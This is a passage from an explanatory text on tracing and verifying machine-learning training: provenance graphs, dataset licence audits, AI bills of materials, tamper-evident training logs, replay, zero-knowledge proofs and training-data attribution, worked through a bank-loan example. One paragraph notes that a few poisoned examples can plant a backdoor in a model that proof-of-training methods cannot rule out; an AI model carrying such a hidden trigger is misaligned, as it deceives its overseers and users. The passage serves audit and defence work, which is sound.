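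Grafberger (2024) develops the same idea further in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*. In databases, a logical query plan describes the operations that answer a question, without specifying how the computer carries them out. Grafberger's plans divide a pipeline into three stages: combining and cleaning tables, converting them into numbers, and training and scoring the model. The approach requires code made up of library operations with known meanings. It also represents training as a single opaque operation that takes in 80,000 loans and produces a network, so the bank can trace a loan only as far as the training run.

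A plan is also useful for experiments. Grafberger's second library, mlwhatif, automatically makes one change to a pipeline and measures the effect on the result. The bank could use it to correct the reading of incomes in its past loans, retrain the network and see whether the network's accuracy or its treatment of different groups changes.

A graph can also be built from a script without running it. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) goes through the script's assignments and matches each input of a step to the most recent step that produced it. This suits an outsider who is allowed to see the code but not the confidential data. However, the graph shows only what the script would do, not which loans it processed or whether the bank ever ran that version. Nor can any method that starts from code detect that an employee corrected some of the incomes in a spreadsheet beforehand.

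### Whose data it was, and on what terms

The bank collected its own loan files, but developers of language models often train on text that other people have collected, so their records must also cover who made each dataset and what the licence permits. In 2023, Mahari and colleagues examined how good these records were. They took 44 popular collections, containing 1,858 text datasets, that developers use for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on narrower material). For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites that host or catalogue datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than the accompanying code, and classified it by the uses it allowed. If there were several, they used the strictest.

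The licence was missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. The annotators reduced this to about 31%. The audit also reports that the three sites listed terms that were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets respectively. Those figures include restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence, so fewer entries were actually wrong. Of the 432 datasets the audit found to be restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use, GitHub 58 and Papers with Code 7. Most of the remaining entries were blank. A wrong entry is more dangerous than a blank one, because it gives a careful developer no reason to look further. Mahari and colleagues think contributors usually made this mistake by copying the licence of the code.

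The audit's count of restricted datasets depends on treating OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. This choice is debatable because the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated.

The sources of the text were also hard to establish. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find them, because creators describe sources in prose and others then repackage the datasets several times. About 22% of the datasets drew on encyclopedias, 16% on social media and 7% on web pages that the creators had not identified.

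Later audits are much larger. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and traced some of the models into software on GitHub. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, assembled 124,278 chains, each from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, the dataset, model and application all carried common permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as copies include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models in these chains included the full licence text. Among the applications, 74.2% included both the text and the notice, compared with 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models.

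The earlier audit checked whether a label matched the creators' terms, whereas Jewitt and colleagues checked for the documents that the licence requires, so these numbers are not evidence that records have deteriorated since 2023. Their finding that 27.59% of models preserve the notices of the datasets behind them is uncertain, because it is based on 58 links, of which 16 passed.

### Bills of materials for AI

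Software companies already keep software bills of materials, which list the packages inside their programs with the origin and licence of each. Standards bodies are extending the format to AI, and Jewitt and colleagues describe two versions. SPDX, a widely used standard for these lists, is gaining profiles that represent datasets, models and the relationships between them. CycloneDX's ML-BOM treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence obligations. The bank's bill of materials would list version 7 of the network, version 12 of the loan data and the Python libraries that the pipeline uses.

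A bill of materials lists what a product contains, whereas a PROV graph records its history. The bill would show that the bank's product contains version 3 of the cleaning code, but not that this code misread Daniel's income on a particular day. It is better for checking whether any of a company's products contains a dataset that its creator has withdrawn. It is also easier to demand from a supplier, who can deliver it with the model without revealing the whole development process.

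The main weakness of these formats is that their entries can be wrong. Jewitt and colleagues object that the formats specify what to record but depend on licence information existing and being reliable. A developer who filled in a bill from Hugging Face's labels in 2023 could have copied any of the 122 false permissions into it, and the bill would still have been complete and correctly formatted.

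### Where the record runs out

Suppose the bank buys a language model and fine-tunes it on customer letters to sort complaints. The bank can record the letters, the code and the purchased model. If the supplier has not disclosed the training data, a backward search ends at the purchased model, and the bank cannot check whether that data overlapped with its test material.

Records of training data are often missing. Jewitt and colleagues started with 152,246 models on Hugging Face: those with at least one "like" from a user, and the models they were built on. They could link only 39,942 of these (26%) to a named training dataset, even after including datasets named for a model's ancestors. One named dataset was enough, so a fine-tuned model could count even if only its small final dataset was named and all of its base model's training data was unknown. The share with complete records must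 therefore be lower still.

Text from the open web is hard to record because the page at a given address can change or disappear. A developer therefore has to save each page, or at least its hash and the date it was collected. A hash alone can only be used to confirm a copy that someone else kept, not to recover the page.

Synthetic data, which a model generates to train other models, has an even longer history. In the 2023 audit, 45.5% of the datasets with non-commercial or academic terms were synthetic, compared with about 13% of the rest, partly because OpenAI's terms counted as a restriction. A useful record of a synthetic example would include the prompt and the exact version of the model that wrote it. Recording that the example derives from all of that model's training data would be correct, but as uninformative as tracing Maria's refusal to 80,000 loans.

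Companies need records to honour deletion requests, and many do not have them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", and honouring it means first finding the data. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, cite press coverage of a leaked Facebook memo containing an estimate that comprehensive tracking of personal data inside the company would take five years and hundreds of person-years of programming. Most software for automating deletion requires engineers to annotate the data or install special infrastructure. Facebook did deploy one such tool, but Liao and colleagues think only a very large company could afford it. None of the tools assures the person who requested deletion that it took place.

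Liao and colleagues propose a protocol called OTRACE that would let people see who holds their data, for what purpose, on what terms and with whom the holder has shared it. The borrower behind loan 48,213 could then see that the bank has her file. The bank would still have to find the networks trained on the file, and deleting it does not change their weights. The bank also has to decide what to keep. PROV's `wasInvalidatedBy` relation records that an entity has come to an end, so the graph can show that her loan record once existed and that somebody deleted it. But if the graph keeps her loan number, the bank still holds something about her, and if it doesn't, nobody can later work out which networks to retrain.

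AI agents need different records. An agent here is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often by searching documents and using other software. Suppose the bank has an agent that reads an application, looks up passages of the lending policy, requests a report from the credit bureau, runs version 7 and writes the letter to the applicant. A record of the language model's training would explain little about any one letter. The bank would also have to record the instructions in the prompt, the passages found, the bureau's reply and the order of the steps.

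Most of this fits into PROV as it stands, even though the format is much older than such systems. The prompt, the passages and the reply are entities, provided that the bank saves their contents, because the bureau may give a different answer tomorrow. The program is an agent in W3C's sense, and `actedOnBehalfOf` can connect it to the team that deployed it. PROV also has plans, entities that set out the steps an agent intends to take. If the bank records its instructions to the program as a plan, a reviewer can compare them with the steps the program took, and might discover that the program wrote the letter before the bureau had replied.

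A log of what a program retrieved doesn't establish that its decision was derived from that material. The log may show that the program retrieved a passage forbidding loans of over four years to the self-employed, and that it then refused a self-employed applicant who wanted a five-year loan. The passage might have decided the matter, or it might have had no effect. To find out, the bank would have to run the program again without the passage, several times if its answers vary.

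## How a training record can be checked

The bank wrote the log of its March training run itself, so a regulator needs to check whether anyone altered the log later, whether it is complete and whether it is true. Suppose the borrower behind loan 48,213 had asked the bank not to train on her data. If the engineers trained on her loan, logged it and deleted the entry in May, they altered the log. If they never logged the batches that contained her loan, the log is incomplete, although nobody altered it. If they logged her loan as test data but trained on it, the log is false, even though it is unaltered and mentions every loan.

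Hashes can reveal the deletion in May. To discover the missing batches or the false entry, the regulator needs evidence from outside the log.

### A Merkle tree over four log entries

A Merkle tree condenses a log of any length into a single hash. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. Real hashes are long (SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits), so this example uses invented three-digit hashes. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, adding the results and keeping the last three digits.

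```
entry 1   version 12 of the loan data loaded      214
entry 2   training started with seed 42           873
entry 3   loan 48,213 assigned to training data   590
entry 4   version 7 of the network saved          106

entries 1 and 2:   7 × 214 + 3 × 873 = 4,117   ->  117
entries 3 and 4:   7 × 590 + 3 × 106 = 4,448   ->  448
root:              7 × 117 + 3 × 448 = 2,163   ->  163
```

In May, an employee changes "training" to "test" in entry 3, and the hash of that entry becomes 335. The hash for entries 3 and 4 is now 7 × 335 + 3 × 106 = 2,663, or 663, and the root is 7 × 117 + 3 × 663 = 2,808, or 808. Anyone who wrote down 163 in March can tell that the log has changed. Someone could easily find another false entry that gives 163 with this toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

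The borrower can also check her own entry without seeing the rest of the log, using only the hashes 106 and 117. She hashes entry 3 to get 590, combines it with 106 to get 448, and combines 117 with that to get 163. For a log of 40,000 entries, she would need 16 hashes.

The root is useful only if the bank cannot replace it. If the bank stores it beside the log, the employee who edits entry 3 can also change the root from 163 to 808. The bank should therefore give the root to an outsider as soon as possible, because edits made before then cannot be detected.

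### FG-Trac

Chen and colleagues built FG-Trac, a system that creates such a log for every training example. It records a hash of each person's identity, whether their data was used for training, validation or testing, and the time, cost and model version of each training event. For models that combine several kinds of data, it can also record how much attention the model gave each kind. It uses gradients from saved checkpoints to estimate how much each training example helped or harmed particular predictions. The hashed identities give limited privacy, because anyone who can list the possible customer numbers can hash them and look for a match.

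FG-Trac gathers the entries into a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can replace an old root unnoticed. The entries stay on the operator's computers. When an authorised person submits a hashed identity, FG-Trac retrieves the matching entries and the other hashes needed to check them. It recomputes the root and compares it with the one on the blockchain. If the roots differ, it withholds the entries and warns of tampering.

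Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Logging lengthened a pass through the training data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, and the logs took up 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes. They then used two collections of brain scans, ABIDE (871 people, for detecting autism) and ADHD-200 (582 people, for detecting attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). A pass took about 2.5 times as long on ABIDE and 2.9 times as long on ADHD-200, partly because FG-Trac also saved gradients. Scoring a person took almost no longer than before.

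For one participant in ADHD-200, FG-Trac returned the role of the person's data, the last pass that used it, and the model's attention weights for the scan (0.53) and the personal details (0.47). It estimated that the participant's data had improved predictions for 22 other people and worsened them for 36. The recomputed roots matched those on the blockchain in every run. The logs had not been falsified, so the test shows that the software works but not that it would catch a dishonest operator.

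On ADHD-200, the model's sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom it identified, rose from 89.6% to 91.8% with logging, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 points. That difference is larger than either standard deviation, although Chen and colleagues say that differences in sensitivity and specificity stayed within one. Logging should not change the result of a repeatable run at all, so either it disturbed the training, for example by using up random numbers, or the training doesn't repeat exactly. Either would be a problem for an auditor who wants to check the log by running the training again.

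A Merkle tree cannot show whether a log entry was true when it was written. Suppose the engineers trained on loan 48,213 but wrote "test" in entry 3 from the start. The entry's hash would be 335, and FG-Trac would put the root 808 on the blockchain. When the regulator asked about the loan, FG-Trac would hash the same false entry, recompute 808 and report a match. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not address operators who bypass or suppress logging before the root is committed.

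A log with missing entries also has a valid root. Numbering the entries helps the regulator find gaps if it knows how many entries there should be. The bank's run had 40,000 updates, so a log with 39,600 entries is missing 400. But if the engineers trained 20 networks and logged only the one they liked best, its log would have no missing entries, and the count would not reveal the other 19.

### Replaying a step

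The regulator can test whether an entry is true by replaying the step. For update 12,000, this requires the weights before the update, the 100 loans in the batch, the code and its settings, and the logged hash of the weights afterwards. The regulator runs the update, hashes the new weights and compares the result with the logged hash. A match shows that this batch and this code produce those weights, but doesn't prove that the bank's computer ran the update in March. Still, if every step matches, from the random starting weights to version 7, the regulator knows that the declared recipe produces version 7, which is usually what matters.

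Hashes match only if the computation gives exactly the same bits both times. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the loans, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random units. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) separates this randomness, which software can control with seeds, from differences caused by hardware. With PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, engineers can repeat a run on a given machine and software release by fixing the seeds and choosing deterministic settings. According to its documentation, results may still differ on another type of processor or another release.

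Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU. They solve this by computing each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

Addition causes a subtler problem because computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. The largest finite number in this format is 65,504, and the values just below it are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the computer rounds this to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

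A GPU divides a long sum among many units, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia GPUs. The A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, while the L40S returned 0. Such differences can grow over a training run because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

### How much difference to allow

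The simplest response is to accept a replay that comes close. Suppose honest replays of one of the bank's updates differ by up to 0.00001 in any weight. A regulator who required identical results would reject honest records. Allowing a difference of 0.00005 would avoid this, but the regulator would then also accept any false result within that distance. Over 40,000 updates, these differences could add up to 2 in a single weight. The regulator would also need the bank's saved weights, not just their hashes, because two nearly identical files have unrelated hashes. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown small differences to be harmless when a dishonest provider is trying to exploit them.

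Researchers have therefore tried to make replays exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer rounds the intermediate results and logs the rounding choices. The auditor follows these choices during the replay and builds a Merkle tree over the results. If the auditor's root differs from the trainer's, comparing the two trees from the top down locates the first checkpoint where the runs diverged. However, as Badash and colleagues point out, the trainer has to store a great many rounding choices.

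Hawkeye leaves the trainer's computation unchanged and imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers into the part of Nvidia's GPUs that multiplies matrices to find out the order in which it adds and when it rounds. They then wrote a program that adds and rounds in the same way. In their tests, its results matched the GPU's bit for bit, including for products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The auditor must know which GPU the trainer used and needs another way to reproduce the training operations that aren't matrix multiplications.

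The company Gensyn instead fixed the order of every operation when it trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. They report that anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or an Nvidia or Apple GPU and get exactly the same result. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so one machine can process the same batches as the original 48 GPUs.

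This made training about five times slower than standard PyTorch. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a standard 16-bit run. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's own arithmetic library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. A replay with the trainer's own software would repeat any error or trick hidden in it.

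### How many steps to replay

Auditors can save time by replaying a random sample of steps. If a share f of the steps is false, the probability that k independent random checks all miss the false steps is (1 − f)^k, so auditors will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose 5% of the bank's 40,000 updates (2,000) are false. With 60 checks, the regulator finds at least one false update with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 0.1% (40) are false, the probability is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%, and raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 checks. These probabilities would be lower if a replay could miss a false update, which may happen if the regulator allows a tolerance. The regulator must also choose which updates to check after the bank has committed to its log. Otherwise, the bank could falsify only updates it knew would not be checked.

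For a language model, even 60 checks take a lot of work. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for eight GPUs, a single GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes to replay one step from the main part of Open-1B's training. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen one, and the 60 checks would take about a month. By also comparing hashes at the steps along the way, the auditor could check about 3,000 steps in total. If 0.1% of the run's steps were false and scattered through it, the auditor would find at least one about 95% of the time, but would be much more likely to miss them if they were in a single block. Replaying the whole run on one GPU would take about 2.4 years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps, which works only if enough people take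 part.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Early proposals relied on spot checks that allowed small differences. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. In this method, the trainer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier replays some of these intervals and accepts results that are close enough to the saved checkpoints. The method assumed that forging a record that passed would take at least as much computation as real training. Later research showed that this assumption was wrong, so a record that passes is weaker evidence of honest training than the proposal intended.

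Proof-of-training-data, which followed in 2023, was meant to confirm which data a model had learned from, using the data, the training code and the checkpoints. Its statistical tests work best when a false declaration concerns a substantial part of the data. But Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few examples were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Neither proof-of-learning nor proof-of-training-data can rule out such a backdoor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, similarly write that proof-of-learning takes little computation but gives only statistical evidence.

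### Signatures and trusted hardware

An auditor who replays a step has to see the data and the weights, which a company may be unwilling to share. A signed build attestation reveals neither. After training, a build server generates a statement that a script with hash A and a dataset with hash B produced a model with hash C, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whose key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

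To believe that C really came from A and B, a reader has to trust the people who control the server. If the bank's engineers can use its key, the attestation is no better as evidence than their own log. Signing takes almost no time, and hashing takes longer for larger files. For Open-1B, hashing the state of the training run took about six seconds per step.

Trusted hardware reduces the need to trust the bank's engineers. A trusted chip runs a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. It also hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the bank ran both the training and FG-Trac's logging this way, an engineer who switched off the logging would change the program's hash. Chen and colleagues suggest using such hardware to counter operators who bypass their logs. Xia and colleagues call it fast,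 but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the way the protected area works.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince a regulator that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the claim as C(x, w) = y, where C is the calculation, x is the public input, w is the secret and y is the public result. For an update to the bank's network, w would include the loans and the weights. The regulator would see only commitments to them, which are short fingerprints like hashes. The bank cannot change the data behind a commitment, but it can prove facts about that data.

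The bank's software first rewrites the update as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. A matrix product consists of many sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the regulator check a sum of 1,024 terms in ten rounds without seeing every term. In each round, the regulator sends a random number and the bank replies with a short polynomial that must fit its previous answer. If the sum is wrong, the bank has to send a wrong polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so the bank has almost no chance of passing the check with a wrong polynomial. For functions that are not sums or products, the bank proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

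The proof covers the calculation in whole numbers. If the bank trained its network with ordinary floating-point numbers, proving a whole-number version of that training would not establish exactly how the bank got version 7.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Among the earlier systems listed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one training update for an image network with 10.1 million weights, and ZKAudit needed 328 seconds for one with 3.5 million. zkLoRA handles language models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It proves that the predictions, the gradients and the change to the weights were computed correctly. Proving one update on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds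 for the slowest of the 13-billion-weight models. At the slower rate, 10,000 updates would take 29 days, not counting the commitments.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, estimate that such a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself. They tested zkLoRA, now called VeriLoRA, on longer texts. An update to a model with 13 billion weights did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte GPU, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

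*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, which needs 16.8 seconds per update in its smaller setting. It combines the proofs into a single proof for the whole run, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. However, Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported, so these times don't show that it would be faster than zkLoRA at 13 billion weights.

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving each update by proving something else. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. Since the trainer cannot change the weights after seeing the text, a good score is real evidence of what the model can do. But it doesn't show which data the model learned from or whether the trainer followed the declared recipe.

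Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights on a passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They got this figure by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial numbers, with some interpolation, rather than by timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights, which is done only once, would take about another half hour.

| Method | What it shows | What the auditor must trust | Cost at the largest size reported |
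|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build attestation | Whose key signed the statement, and that nobody has changed it | The people who control the server and its key | About 6 seconds to hash the training state at 1.6 billion weights (Donaghy and colleagues) |
| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | The manufacturer and the chip's protections | Fast, but without a figure for training (Xia and colleagues) |
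| Exact replay | The declared step gives the recorded weights | The replay software, and other auditors for the steps they check | Training about 5 times slower at 1.6 billion weights (Donaghy and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | An update followed the declared calculation on committed data | The cryptography and the proof software | 249 seconds per update at 13 billion weights, plus up to 554 seconds for commitments (zkLoRA) |
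| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A committed model gets a stated score on text the auditor chose | The cryptography and the proof software | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion weights (Liang and colleagues) |

All of these methods can confirm that a calculation was done correctly even when its data are false. Suppose the cleaning code misread past borrowers' incomes, as it misread Daniel's. The bank could still sign the hash of the resulting file, train on it inside trusted hardware and prove every update. The regulator could replay the training and get exactly version 7. To find the mistake, somebody would have to compare the incomes in the file with the borrowers' original forms.

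Replay is the best choice for the bank's network. With only 3,457 weights, the whole training run would take minutes on an ordinary computer, so a regulator with access to the loan files could repeat all 40,000 updates instead of a sample. A zero-knowledge proof would be better if the auditor were not allowed to see the files. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where the need for confidentiality and certainty can justify the computation they require.

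## Tracing an output to training examples and to computation inside the model

The bank could make three claims about loan 48,213 and its refusal of Maria's application. It could say that the loan was in the training data, which is a claim about the record that a log and a replay can support. It could say that the loan raised Maria's score, which is a causal claim. It means that her score would have been lower if the bank had trained the network without the loan. No log contains that other score, so somebody has to estimate it or retrain the network that way. Finally, the bank could say that the loan resembles Maria's application. That is only a similarity between two files, and it could also be true of one of the 20,000 test loans, from which the network learned nothing.

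The same distinctions apply when a language model writes a sentence that also appears on a web page. Even if that page was in the training data, it may not have affected the model's output, and pages that share none of the sentence's wording may have.

### Estimating the effect of one loan

The obvious way to measure how loan 48,213 affected Maria's score is to retrain the network without that loan and score her again. If a run takes two minutes, doing this for each of the 80,000 training loans would take 111 days, and the developer of a large language model may be unable to afford even one extra run. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore estimates the effect from the finished model, using a technique from statistics.

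Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss on n examples. The average gradient is then zero, since otherwise another small step would lower the loss further. Now give one example, z, slightly more emphasis by adding ε times its loss to the average. This adds ε × g(z) to the gradient, where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the weights have to move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula for this movement. Leaving z out corresponds to setting ε to −1/n, which cancels its share of the average, and the effect on the loss for another case, z′, follows:

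```
change in the weights:               −ε H⁻¹ g(z)
change in loss on z′ without z:      (1/n) g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z)
```

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Maria has no repayment outcome, so the bank has to choose a label for her. If it chooses "default", the model's loss for her falls as her score rises, and a positive result means her score would be lower without the loan in the training data. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets positive influence scores similarly: removing the example should reduce the model's confidence in its prediction.

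The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight. Suppose a model predicts the same number of missed payments for everybody, and learns that number from five borrowers who missed 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 payments. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the borrower who missed 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore estimates that leaving her out changes the prediction by −6/5, from 4 to 2.8, while retraining without her gives 2.5.

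This error shrinks as the dataset grows when we remove a single example, but it is more serious for groups. If we also remove the borrower who missed 4 payments, the estimate remains 2.8 because her gradient is zero, but the true prediction falls to 2. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the weights a lot, which makes the simple estimate unreliable. They added a correction that improved the estimates for linear models.

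Neural networks also violate the assumption that training has reached the lowest possible loss. The bank stops training after 50 passes, whether or not the loss could fall further. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for such models, but report that the estimates can still be useful. The size of the Hessian is also a problem. It has 3,457², or about 12 million, entries for the bank's network, and would have 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by computing only its products with particular lists of numbers.

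### Following the loss through training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. When the network trains on z with step size η, its weights move by −η g(z). If the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by about η g(z) · g(z′). The paper's method, TracIn, adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z. If the total is positive, z is a proponent of the prediction, and if it is negative, z is an opponent.

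The bank has not saved the weights at all 40,000 steps. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints, where ηᵢ is the step size and gᵢ the gradient at checkpoint i:

```
TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′)
```

An example network has two weights and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the gradient for loan 48,213 is (1, 2) and the gradient for Maria's application, labelled "default", is (2, 1). At the second, the gradient is (1, −1) for the loan and (1, 2) for Maria's application.

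```
checkpoint 1:   1 × 2 + 2 × 1      =  4
checkpoint 2:   1 × 1 + (−1) × 2   = −1
sum before weighting by step size:    3
```

With step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01, the weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39. Each batch contains 100 loans, so one loan accounts for a hundredth of a step, and the estimated fall in Maria's loss is 0.0039. That corresponds to a change of about 0.001 in her score of 0.31. Her score would have to drop by 0.06 for the bank to approve her, so even a loan that counted against her would almost certainly not have caused the denial by itself.

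TracInCP assumes that the network trains on every example once between checkpoints, and it uses the gradients at the checkpoint in place of those at the step when the example was used. As *Simfluence* (2023) explains, the network was probably training on another example at the checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save effort. In the example above, that would give −1, making the loan appear to have lowered Maria's score. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last one did, because gradients become small late in training. Unusual examples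 with very large gradients can also receive exaggerated scores.

A high score is no evidence that the loan was in the training data. Garima and colleagues note that one can calculate TracInCP for an example the network never trained on, and the score then estimates the effect that training on it would have had. If the engineers had put loan 48,213 in the test data, the calculation above would still give 3. FG-Trac also estimates influence from checkpoint gradients, so it needs its log to establish who was in the training data.

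Garima and colleagues tested TracInCP by giving 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels. A mislabelled image should have a large influence on the network's prediction for that image, since few others support the label. The researchers ranked the images by this influence, using only the network's last layer for each of the three methods they compared. TracInCP's top 20% contained over 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions and a third method found less than half. TracInCP is therefore a good way to look for errors in the bank's labels, but this experiment didn't test whether its scores predict the effect of removing a loan from the training data.

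TracIn and influence functions measure slightly different things. TracIn divides the total fall in loss during training among the examples, whereas influence functions estimate what would change if one example were missing. Suppose the training data contains two copies of loan 48,213. Removing one might change almost nothing, because the network still learns from the other, so an influence function would give each copy a low score. Garima and colleagues consider this a defect, since the copies matter together, and their criticism is fair if the goal is to find out what the network learned from. But if the borrower asks what would happen without her record, she needs the effect of removal, and the bank should remove both copies to measure it.

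### Checking the estimates by retraining

Retraining is the best check on any of these methods, but a change of random seed can spoil the comparison. Two runs of the bank's training with different seeds would give different results for about 7% of applicants, which would hide the effect of one loan in 80,000. The engineers should therefore keep the seed, the order of the loans and the batches the same. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for tracing outputs to training data, sets the loss of the omitted examples to zero instead of removing them, so the order and batches don't change.

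They also measured how well four methods predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text, then repeated the training 400 times. In this kind of test, each new run uses a random part of the data. The researchers add up the scores of the examples in that part to predict how well the new model will do on a given passage. They then compare the predicted ranking of the models with the real one. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Quirke and colleagues averaged the results over 50 passages.

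| Method | How it estimates an example's effect | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backward through every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats each as uniform | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Applies an influence function to one checkpoint, with a simplified Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Applies an influence function to one checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

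MAGIC came close to predicting the experiment's results, while the other three were much weaker. On a second measure, which uses the size of the differences as well as their order, TrackStar's correlation was 0.206, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation between models. Using TrackStar to identify the one document behind an answer will often give the wrong document, but it may still help narrow a huge collection to a list worth examining closely.

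MAGIC's accuracy depends on information saved during training, so nobody can apply it to the original training of a model whose developer released only the finished weights. In one version, the stored data grows with the square root of the number of steps, which means roughly 200 saved states for the bank's 40,000 steps. Another version stores less but repeats more of the computation. MAGIC also describes only a single run, and the same loan might have a different effect with another seed, so Quirke and colleagues suggest averaging over several runs.

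Methods that need less computation can handle larger models. On a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, Bergson completed the calculation for a model of up to 14 billion weights with EK-FAC, and for one of 72 billion with a plain product of gradients. The amount of training data also matters, and modern language models are usually trained on far more data than these tests used.

Researchers can still check a group of examples on a larger model with two extra training runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, changing only small added matrices, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to a test of biosecurity knowledge. When they trained it again without the top 10% of tokens, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that MAGIC found the right group, but not that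 it ranked the tokens within the group correctly.

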